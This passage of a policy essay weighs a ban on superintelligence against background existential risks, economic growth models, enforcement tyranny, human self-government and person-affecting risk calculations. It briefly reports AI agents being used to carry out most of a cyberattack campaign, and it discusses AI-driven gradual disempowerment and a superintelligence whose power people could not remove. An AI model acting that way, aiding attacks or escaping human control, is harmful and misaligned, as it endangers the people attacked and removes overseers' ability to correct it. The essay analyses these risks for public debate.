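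| Hazard per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0 |
| Always 1/6 | 16 percent | About 1 in 80 million | 0 |
| 1/6, then 1/7, 1/8 and so on | 33 percent | 5 percent | 0 |
| 1/6, then half as much each century | 70 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |

A constant hazard, however low, makes eventual catastrophe certain and so limits how much the future can be worth. A falling hazard can still make catastrophe certain if it falls too slowly. In the third row, the chance of surviving n centuries is 5/(n + 5), which shrinks towards zero. In the last row, the hazard falls much faster, and all the future hazards add up to only 1/3. People can survive indefinitely only if that total is finite. A tool-only civilisation could therefore live through a dangerous century or two, but it would have to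 keep getting safer afterwards.

### Possible causes of extinction

Natural threats are the best understood because people have lived with them for so long. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord notes that humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. He concludes that the total natural risk is below 1 in 2,000 per century. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) cite a stricter upper limit of 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived it from records of large natural disasters and from how long mammal species usually last.

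The same method fails for nuclear war. People have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and even if the risk of extinction were 10 percent per century, they would have had a 92 percent chance of surviving this long. Ord has to rely on judgement instead, and he puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years at about 1 in 1,000. A nuclear war is much more likely than that, but to cause an existential catastrophe it would also have to kill even the people in remote places or leave the survivors unable ever to rebuild. He gives the same figure for climate change and for other environmental damage, such as the loss of species. In *The Precipice Revisited*, his 2024 update, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

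Ord is far more worried about engineered pandemics. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he puts the risk at 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Evolution does not favour a germ that kills all its hosts, but a person could design one. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) notes that researchers once accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, far more lethal. Other researchers later produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice.

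Mirror life is a newer concern. The molecules in living things can be left- or right-handed, like gloves, and nearly all organisms use the same versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that someone might eventually build bacteria from the mirror-image versions. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not infect them, so they might spread through people, animals and crops. The scientists gave no probability of extinction, but they thought that building mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try.

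Few people outside biology had heard of mirror life before 2024, which is a reason to allow for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen risks caused by human activity, and a 1 in 50 chance from a group of other risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists these other risks as lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

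Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. His estimates for the other risks combine to about 9 percent. At that rate per century, humanity would have a 39 percent chance of surviving ten centuries. More than half of the 9 percent comes from his categories for unforeseen and mixed risks, for which there is hardly any evidence.

### How far the estimates disagree

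Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls even this range surprisingly precise and suggests the figures could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. It recruited 80 experts, most of whom specialized in the risks in question, and 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The table compares the two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 with Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over 100 years. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse and dystopia.

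| Cause | Ord | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Nuclear war | 0.1 percent | 0.55 percent | 0.074 percent |
| AI | 10 percent | 3 percent | 0.38 percent |
| All causes | 17 percent | 6 percent | 1 percent |

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. Superforecasters have a better track record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. The experts know more about how a pandemic might happen, though people who worry about a danger are also more likely to become experts on it.

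*Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes* (Grilo, 2022) combines forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus with guesses about how often each kind of disaster would lead to extinction. Its estimate of the risk from engineered diseases is about a third of Ord's, and its estimate for nuclear war is about a tenth of his. Grilo later put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, less than a millionth of Ord's estimate. Much of the difference comes from judging how likely a war that kills most people is to go on to kill everyone. Forecasters can study how wars begin, but they have no data on that final step.

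Subtracting AI from the totals leaves a risk of roughly 3 percent for the experts and 0.6 percent for the superforecasters. If these risks were constant for each century, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be 74 percent using the experts' figure and 94 percent using the superforecasters'.

Someone unsure which estimate to trust should average these survival chances, not the hazards. Suppose the true hazard per century is equally likely to be Ord's 9 percent or the superforecasters' 0.6 percent. The chance of surviving 100 centuries is then 27 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the superforecasters are right. Using the average hazard of 4.8 percent would give less than 1 percent, so averaging the hazards understates the chance of long survival.

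### How AI tools change the danger

Most of these estimates date from before AI could give much help in a laboratory. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could help novices with the kind of work needed to make a virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biological tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models.

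The models did not help people finish the core sequence of tasks. About 5 percent of the group with AI finished it, compared with 7 percent of the group without AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is good evidence that models in mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent virologists. It does not rule out a moderate benefit, and it did not test how much AI would help a trained biologist. Leading models have also improved a great deal since then.

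Experts asked about stronger models have expected a larger effect. Longterm Wiki reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which AI raised the estimated yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. At those rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century would rise from 26 to 78 percent. Such an epidemic would be a disaster but very far from extinction. The experts also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting safeguards on models could bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4 percent.

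*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that safeguards on chatbots miss the main problem. Its author thinks nobody can yet make a germ that would kill everyone, because biologists do not know enough. Any tool that speeds up biology in general brings that knowledge closer, even if the tool refuses every dangerous request. If scientists would otherwise need 100 years to learn how, tools that doubled their pace would cut that to 50. The genome models that helped design working viruses that infect bacteria show how close useful and dangerous knowledge can be. A tool-only settlement that encouraged medical AI would therefore make some of this danger arrive sooner, though not as soon as superintelligence would.

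One commenter objects that AI might also speed up vaccines, monitoring and policing, so dangerous research would not necessarily outpace these defenses. Another thinks governments may already be able to make a world-ending germ but have no reason to. On that view, the danger comes mainly from small groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to acquire weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s. AI would then matter most as a teacher and assistant to such groups, the use that safeguards can restrict.

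AI has already done more in computer attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded. Defenders have similar tools. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them.

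Defenders may well win in cybersecurity. A software company can send a patch to every customer within days, whereas doctors need months or years to make a vaccine and give it to billions of people. One commenter under the biology post cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find many unknown security flaws, and argues that defenders who get such a model slightly before attackers can fix the flaws first. This works only if organisations install the patches, and hospitals and power companies often run old software.

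A computer attack is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but Nielsen notes that it could reach the systems that control nuclear weapons. A tool-only settlement might help by removing the most autonomous attackers, but it could also leave law-abiding defenders waiting for human approval while criminals ran illegal copies of the same agents at full speed. Defensive software would probably need an exemption.

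### Would superintelligence make the world safer?

Bostrom expects the background risk to grow as people invent powerful technologies other than AI. He thinks an aligned superintelligence could reduce that risk by predicting the results of major decisions, helping governments avoid wars and countering new bioweapons. Alexander thought synthetic biology was the threat most likely to kill everyone in a future without AI. He worried less about slower threats because he expected new technology to change the situation before they became critical, but that expectation is much less reassuring under a permanent ban on superintelligence.

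The case for building superintelligence is strongest when the background risk of extinction is high and the alternative is never to build it. Suppose building it carries a 20 percent risk of destroying humanity but then cuts the background risk to 0.1 percent a century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 79 percent. Under a ban with a background risk of 9 percent a century, that chance is 39 percent, and the ban becomes the more dangerous choice after less than 250 years. If the background risk is 1 percent a century, the ban remains safer for almost 2,500 years.

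The same reasoning gives little support for haste, because safety research can make a delay worthwhile. Bostrom mentions a simple model of this choice by Binder. If research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, people should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1 percent, which takes about 30 years if it starts at 20 percent. This calculation covers only humanity's survival, and its background hazard is slightly higher than Ord's estimate. A lower hazard would justify a longer wait.

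In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, Nielsen doubts that superintelligence would protect people in the way Bostrom hopes. To stop anyone from ever making a deadly germ, it would have to control all advanced biology, and perhaps everyone who understood it. The danger would be smallest if AI moved almost at once from speeding up research to controlling everything, but people would then have very little time to align it. If AI improved slowly, they would have more time for alignment, but there would also be more years in which someone could misuse the new biology. Nielsen adds that a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted would still be dangerous if they were a doomsday cult.

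The objection is weaker against a superintelligence that mainly improves defences. Cheap air filters, better masks and vaccines that doctors could produce within days would reduce the danger without anyone controlling all of biology. But people may not need superintelligence for these. A commenter suggests directing AI tools towards detecting new diseases and watching for dangerous purchases. Human scientists also warned about mirror life before anyone could build it.

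How well defences work can depend on the order in which people invent things. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Instructions for making a germ may be a recipe for ruin in one society and harmless in another whose people are already immune. A government that pays for defences first can therefore prevent some recipes from working. Nielsen fears that other recipes may defeat almost any defence, in which case the only protection would be to stop people from discovering or using them. A superintelligence would probably find such recipes sooner than people, but it might also be better at preventing their use. A tool-only society would therefore probably have more time before it faced them, but might have weaker means of stopping them.

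Institutions have a mixed record. Governments negotiated limits on nuclear arsenals and eliminated most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But another commenter argues that the United States is less prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, because people trust health authorities less and governments have cut those authorities' budgets. Tools can detect an outbreak, but governments still have to pay for them and act on the warning.

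### Economic growth and safety

Economists have argued that ending technological progress, which might seem the safest course, would make catastrophe certain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed the argument in 2020 and later revised it with the economist Philip Trammell. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner writes that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

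Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with risks that come from having a technology, such as nuclear war in a world with nuclear weapons. They assume that if technology stops advancing, this hazard stays the same forever, so catastrophe is certain. Going backwards would not help either. A disaster that returned the world to 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If further advances can make people safe, faster progress reduces the number of years they spend in danger.

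This does not explain why the future should be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer is that richer people will pay more for safety. In their model, society could consume an amount A, which rises with technology, but it consumes only a fraction x of this and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The hazard is

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

where α measures how much technology adds to the danger and β how much consumption adds to it. A poor society sets x at one, because people need everything they produce, and the hazard rises as technology advances. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call a rise followed by a fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about inequality.

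In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption the same, x halves and so does the hazard (2 × 1/4). People would normally consume some of the gain. With the values Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose, each doubling eventually raises consumption by 32 percent and lowers the hazard by 13 percent. At 2 percent growth, the hazard then halves about every 170 years, which is fast enough for survival to be possible.

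They find a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely if the risk of catastrophe today is 0.1 percent a year. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. The result depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they become richer. If this happens too slowly, people never spend enough on safety and catastrophe is certain.

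Slow growth can also be fatal in the model. With these values, if technology grew only in proportion to the fourth power of time, the hazard would fall too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely. An economy that levelled off because it ran out of researchers would do even worse. But under a tool-only settlement, tools would continue to improve, perhaps for centuries, and people could spend the extra income on safety.

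The model also treats all technology as advancing together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that governments may do more good by encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer germs. A ban on superintelligence is such a selective restriction, so their case for growth does not count directly against it unless the ban would also greatly slow other technology.

Superintelligence mostly poses a different kind of risk, which comes from developing a technology for the first time. People who never develop the technology avoid this risk altogether. Developing it faster may increase the risk, reduce it or make no difference, depending on whether running several dangerous experiments at once is worse than running them one after another. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) is about how this risk combines with the risk from existing technology. If hurried experiments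 are more dangerous, there may be a limit to how fast people should go, but the safest speed is above zero whenever existing technology poses any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the abstract of their paper's newest version that the safest speed is typically positive and "may easily be high".

Critics doubt several of the model's assumptions. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, describes the philosopher David Thorstad's objection to the 2020 version, which tied risk to consumption. Thorstad thinks the worst risks come from technology, so consuming less would not reduce them much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem because technology raises the hazard directly. They accept another of his points, that writers have usually asserted that the present danger is temporary without giving much reason. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*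 argues that rival countries may build dangerous weapons however rich they become, because each fears conquest by the others.

A reader of *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that stopping now could be safer for a long time if the hazard is low today and has yet to peak. Stagnation still ends in catastrophe in the model, but at a very low hazard that might take hundreds of thousands of years. People could also remove some dangers without new technology, for instance by dismantling nuclear weapons.

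Growth can increase the risk of extinction if safety depends more on the passage of time than on wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which laws and other protections improve at the same pace however fast technology advances. In that example, humanity may survive forever if technology grows slightly more slowly than time passes, but has no chance of doing so if it grows slightly faster. Wealth may well do little to speed up improvements in treaties and trust between governments, which favours slower progress with tools over the sudden advance that superintelligence might bring.

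### Tyranny as a result of enforcement

A ban could also create a new existential risk. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that only a global government could enforce a worldwide moratorium, and that such a government would greatly raise the chance of permanent tyranny. Ord counts a dystopia from which humanity can never recover as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. If the baseline risk of existential catastrophe were 1 percent a century and enforcing the ban added another percentage point, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten centuries would fall from about 90 to 82 percent.

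In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett accepts that a pause would give people more time for safety research, philosophy and policy, but warns that governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce it. At first, inspectors could watch a few chip factories and large data centres, much as they now watch nuclear plants. If better methods eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch homes and offices as well.

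Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries ignore them or refuse to sign them, and that people would not support a ban that interfered with their own laptops. David Manheim, another participant in the debate Alexander was reviewing, noted that existing treaties have done some good and none has led to global tyranny. Alexander also observed that California had almost stopped home construction without a police state, which people a century ago would have thought impossible.

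These are good reasons to expect a weak ban to fail before it becomes tyrannical. They are less reassuring about a ban that has to last forever, because every time computers improved, governments would have to either let it fail or tighten their control. Tool AI would also make strict control easier than it was for past dictators, since governments could watch everyone using programs that only recognise faces and read messages, without needing autonomous or general AI.

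A superintelligence that protected humanity from every deadly germ might need as much power over people as a government enforcing a ban on superintelligence. It would have to watch biology laboratories, while the government would watch computers, and nobody could be sure of removing it if it abused that power. The government could abuse its power too, but it would depend on human officials, who might refuse to obey. A treaty could reduce the danger further by limiting inspections to large computing facilities and requiring each country's legislature to approve any extension to personal computers.

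## What people would keep by staying in charge

Rulers who need human soldiers and officials cannot ignore them entirely. That check on power should be counted in T, the value of the tool-only world, along with medicine and income. Defenders of human control also want communities to keep the power to decide their own future, and people to keep doing work that matters because somebody needs it done.

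The effect of these goods on the estimate depends on whether a successful superintelligence would preserve them. In the earlier example, success was worth 100, the tool-only world 20 and extinction nothing. Suppose those values left out goods worth 10, so the tool-only world is really worth 30. If the goods would survive success, the value of success rises to 110. The gross loss is still 80, but the break-even probability rises from 20 to 27 percent because people have more to lose from failure. If success would end the goods, its value stays at 100, the gross loss falls to 70 and the break-even probability rises to 30 percent.

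### Collective self-government

People can value governing themselves even when someone else would govern better. A town's residents may prefer a badly placed bridge they voted for to a perfectly placed one built by a governor they never chose.

O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists settles the future for everybody. He points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. Voters have reason to doubt that they can restrain a company if its own board cannot. But this is an objection to the way companies now make the decision, and it would lose much of its force if elected governments chose to build a superintelligence after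 a long public debate.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that very powerful AI would absorb power instead of giving it to its makers, so a race between the United States and China would only determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". If the makers did keep control, one company or government would hold that power.

People might not be free under an aligned superintelligence, even if it left them in charge because they valued that. It could protect elections, advise only when asked and otherwise stay out of politics, much as a constitutional monarch does. But in *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By his standard, people who governed themselves only because a superintelligence allowed it would not be free either.

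A reliable off switch would answer much of Pettit's objection, since people could then take power away from the machine. But they would also have to be able to manage without the machine. No government today could switch off its country's electricity for a year, and a society that had relied on superintelligence for decades might be just as unable to switch it off.

People could also lose the habit of deciding. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Tools that give good advice also carry some of this risk, so a ban on superintelligence would only reduce it.

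### Work that somebody needs

In *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog say that people get four things from a job besides pay: excellence at something, a contribution to society, community and recognition. A choir or a chess club can supply most of these. Contribution is harder to replace, because it requires work that other people would be worse off without.

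In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. He thinks people could adapt to losing their jobs by learning to use leisure well, but it would be harder to adapt if effort outside work lost its point too. Few people would exercise for their health if a pill had the same effect, or study if a machine could put the knowledge in their heads. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would raise their child better.

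Bostrom finds that much would remain, including pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, and ties to other people and to traditions. People could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals that rule out shortcuts. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot gains nothing from a helicopter. People can also give each other such purposes. For example, if a man wants a song that his sister wrote herself, no machine can write it for her. Bostrom accepts that some kinds of purpose would shrink, but he thinks life could still be extraordinarily good.

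Bernard Suits had explored the same idea in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued that people with nothing left to achieve would spend their lives on games. But at the end of the book, the main character foresees people who cannot bear to think their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than computer-built ones, call the computers enemies of humanity, and finally outlaw them.

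Susan Wolf gives a more direct reason for doubt in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She argues that a meaningful life requires loving something worth loving, so a man who happily rolled a stone up a hill forever would be content, but his life would not be meaningful. On her view, making a pointless task difficult does not give it meaning. Art, knowledge and friendship could still make a life meaningful, since they are worthwhile even when nobody depends on them.

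An aligned superintelligence could leave painting to painters, but it could leave nursing as it is only if patients stayed ill. Nurses matter because people suffer without them, so withholding cures to keep nurses useful would sacrifice the patients. Few nurses would accept that. The pleasure of helping is therefore a weak reason to keep serious problems unsolved.

Scientific discovery is a better example for the defenders of real need, because an unsolved problem in pure mathematics hurts nobody. A superintelligence could withhold the answer, but mathematicians would know they could have asked for it. Some would enjoy the search anyway, as people enjoy crosswords, while others would feel they were no longer adding to human knowledge.

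Tool AI would erode these goods too, though more slowly. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm describe an "achievement gap" that opens when machines take over the skilled part of a job and leave people with less to be proud of. A programmer who approves an agent's code changes is still necessary, but may take little satisfaction in the work.

### Power that comes from being needed

People also have power because governments and companies cannot manage without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose this power without any machine seizing control. The paper argues that institutions stay responsive because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because institutions depend on human labour and thought. AI that replaces this labour would weaken both kinds of control.

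The process starts in the economy. Once AI does a job more cheaply than a person, companies that keep their staff lose business to companies that replace them. As wages shrink, workers lose bargaining power and influence as customers. Governments then collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they have less reason to keep workers educated, healthy or satisfied.

Oil states offer a partial precedent. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on income from resources, and their rulers often see little reason to consult citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, but its democracy was well established before the oil money arrived. A country with strong institutions might also stay democratic after a shift to AI revenue, at least if it prepared in advance.

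Automated police and soldiers would not desert a government, as human ones can. AI could write and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow or challenge. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, rich AI companies could lobby for rules that favour automation, and a public that gets its news from AI may not notice what it is losing.

Workers could lose much of their leverage over the government if machines ran without them. Workers receive about 58 percent of US business income. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, a general strike would threaten at least 58 percent of its revenue from business, and more if the machines stopped without operators. If wages fell to 5 percent of business income and the machines ran by themselves, the same strike would threaten only 5 percent of that revenue.

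Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system would not stop people from losing power. A company's AI could do exactly what its owners wanted and still put everyone else out of work, because owners who refused to automate would go bankrupt. A single superintelligence that served everybody could prevent this by restraining competition between companies, and it could guarantee each person an income and a vote. Whether it did would depend on whose values its makers had given it, and people who disliked the result could not force a change by striking or refusing to pay taxes.

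In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the scenario leaves out the people who would fight back. He points out that its feedback loops all make matters worse, as if society would see catastrophe coming and not organise against it. He borrows an image from a history of warfare, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through.

This is a fair criticism of any prediction that disempowerment will happen smoothly. It is less reassuring about the later stages, because most of the usual forms of resistance work only against people who need something from the resisters. Opposition would have the best chance early, while companies still employ workers and governments still tax them.

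The mechanism does not require superintelligence, so a tool-only settlement would prevent it only if it kept people necessary. Rules like Aguirre's would help by reserving some essential tasks for humans, which in Jones and Tonetti's model also keeps most income with workers. A settlement that let narrow machines together do every job would protect people much less, because automated factories and police forces could be narrow tools whose owners would still need few other people.

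### Whether the public wants superintelligence

Some of the resistance that Jedlička expects has begun. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

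Several polls have asked Americans about limits on AI development. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) could choose between never building superhuman AI and building it later. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about building it before companies could control it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll about that bill, conducted by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress.

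| Poll | Who paid | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30 percent never; about 34 percent only once it is safe and controllable; 16 percent as normal business or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | The institute itself | 1,007 likely voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 | Should companies wait to build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control? | 82 percent agree; 8 percent disagree |
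| Data for Progress | No client named | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Support for pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68 percent support; 25 percent oppose |

The first poll is the most useful here because it distinguishes a permanent ban from a delay. Fewer than a third of respondents chose a permanent ban, although nearly two-thirds opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions. In the other poll, respondents had to accept or reject the bill's two parts together, so some of the 68 percent who supported it may mainly have wanted the pause.

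Both organisations that paid for the polls want tighter limits on AI. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's mission as educating the public about the need for oversight to reduce the catastrophic risks of superintelligence. The wording of the questions may have influenced the answers. The first poll included a balanced statement that proponents promised "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks", but it also included the claim that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only weeks. The second asked people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement.

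Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, they preferred standards by 66 to 21 percent. When it asked them to choose between no regulation and a ban until research proved such systems safe, they preferred the ban by 63 to 17.

Polls by news organisations and independent researchers also find caution, though their questions are about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent hold this view, while 2 percent say AI is advancing too slowly. An AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found almost the same share, 64 percent, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very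 important for the government to keep AI under human control. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults with YouGov, very few wanted to stop AI completely.

Many people see good reasons on both sides. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58 percent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 65 percent called replacing human decision-making a good reason not to, so at least 23 percent must have said both. Only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

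### When some people have more to gain

A poll counts everyone equally, even though some people would gain much more from superintelligence than others. In a town of 100, for example, 20 old or sick residents might each gain 30 years of life, while the other 80 would each lose self-government and purpose that they value as much as five years of life. The town would vote 80 to 20 against superintelligence, although the gains would total 600 years and the losses the equivalent of 400.

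This is a reason not to let a majority settle what is best, and a moral theory that gives priority to the worst off would make it stronger. But the 20 would also be exposing the other 80 to the risk of extinction, and being entitled to accept a dangerous operation for yourself doesn't give you the right to impose one on your neighbours.

We can't assume that older people, who would have the most to gain from a cure for ageing, want AI to be developed faster. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Other polls find younger people more negative. The Pulse of NH reports that 65 percent of adults under 30 think AI is bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. These two polls asked different questions, and neither asked about a cure for ageing.

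Some of the reluctance may come from people accepting what they cannot change. The philosopher Jon Elster called such attitudes adaptive preferences and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People who have always expected to die by 90 may persuade themselves that this is long enough, and might change their minds if a treatment existed. That is a reason to ask them again when the facts change, but it doesn't entitle anyone to ignore their answer now, especially since hope can distort judgement as much as resignation can.

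The poor might gain most from rapid growth, but many of them own little besides their ability to work, so they would also lose most if nobody needed their labor. Whether they should welcome superintelligence depends on how sure they could be of getting a share of the wealth.

Self-government is a weak argument for an irreversible ban. If today's voters have the right to refuse superintelligence, later voters should have the right to accept it, perhaps when they know more about alignment. A ban that each generation could repeal would preserve both rights.

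### What would survive success

People could keep elections, legal rights, a secure income, crafts, games, friendship and the arts under a superintelligence that served everyone. They would lose these only if it failed or served a few owners. Losing them would make failure worse, but they do not reduce the gross loss from never building superintelligence.

Even a successful superintelligence would end people's power to make rulers listen by refusing to work. It would also leave self-government dependent on the machine's restraint, unless people kept an off switch they could use without serious harm to themselves. And it would remove most of the need for people to heal, feed and protect others, because meeting that need is a large part of what success means. The value of what people would keep by staying in charge should be subtracted from the gross loss of never building superintelligence,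 though much of the need for human help is somebody else's suffering.

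## The loss judged by the interests of people alive now

The person-affecting view holds that an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people. If only people alive now count, extinction is bad because it would kill about eight billion people, and the generations who would never be born add nothing to the loss. On this view, most of what living people would lose without superintelligence is years of life. Bostrom weighs those years against the risk of extinction in his 2026 paper. He offers this as one perspective among several, leaves future generations for later work, and says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

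### Now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, which compares 40 more years of life with 1,400, launching at once beats never launching as long as x, the risk that the superintelligence kills everyone, is below about 97 percent. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

A person's yearly chance of dying is m0 before superintelligence is launched (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m1 after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent). The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. Dividing quality by the chance of dying gives the quality-adjusted years a person can expect, so the fraction compares those expected years without superintelligence to those with it.

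The 97 percent limit depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 33 percent (1 − 40/60). If each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

### When distant years count for less

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Economists call this pure time preference and represent it with a yearly discount rate, d. The value of a person's remaining life is then 1/(m + d) instead of 1/m. At a rate of 3 percent, a year of life 50 years from now counts about 22 percent as much as a year now, and living forever would be worth about 33 present years (1 ÷ 0.03).

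Bostrom uses discounting to decide when to launch, but discounting has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. At a 3 percent discount rate, life without superintelligence is worth 18.2 years, or 1/(0.025 + 0.03), and life with it is worth 32.6. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent without discounting to 44 percent. If tool medicine also raised remaining life to 100 years, life without superintelligence would be worth 25 years and the highest acceptable risk would be 23 percent. The table repeats the calculation for all the discount rates in his paper, assuming that life is equally good either way.

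| Yearly discount rate | Highest acceptable risk with 40 years left | With 100 years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 percent | 93 percent |
| 1.5 percent | 61 percent | 37 percent |
| 3 percent | 44 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 percent | 32 percent | 15 percent |

These limits are probably somewhat high, because the formula gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. Most people are fairly safe for decades and die in old age, so more of their remaining years come soon. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, those years would be worth 23.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and the limit would be 28 percent instead of 44.

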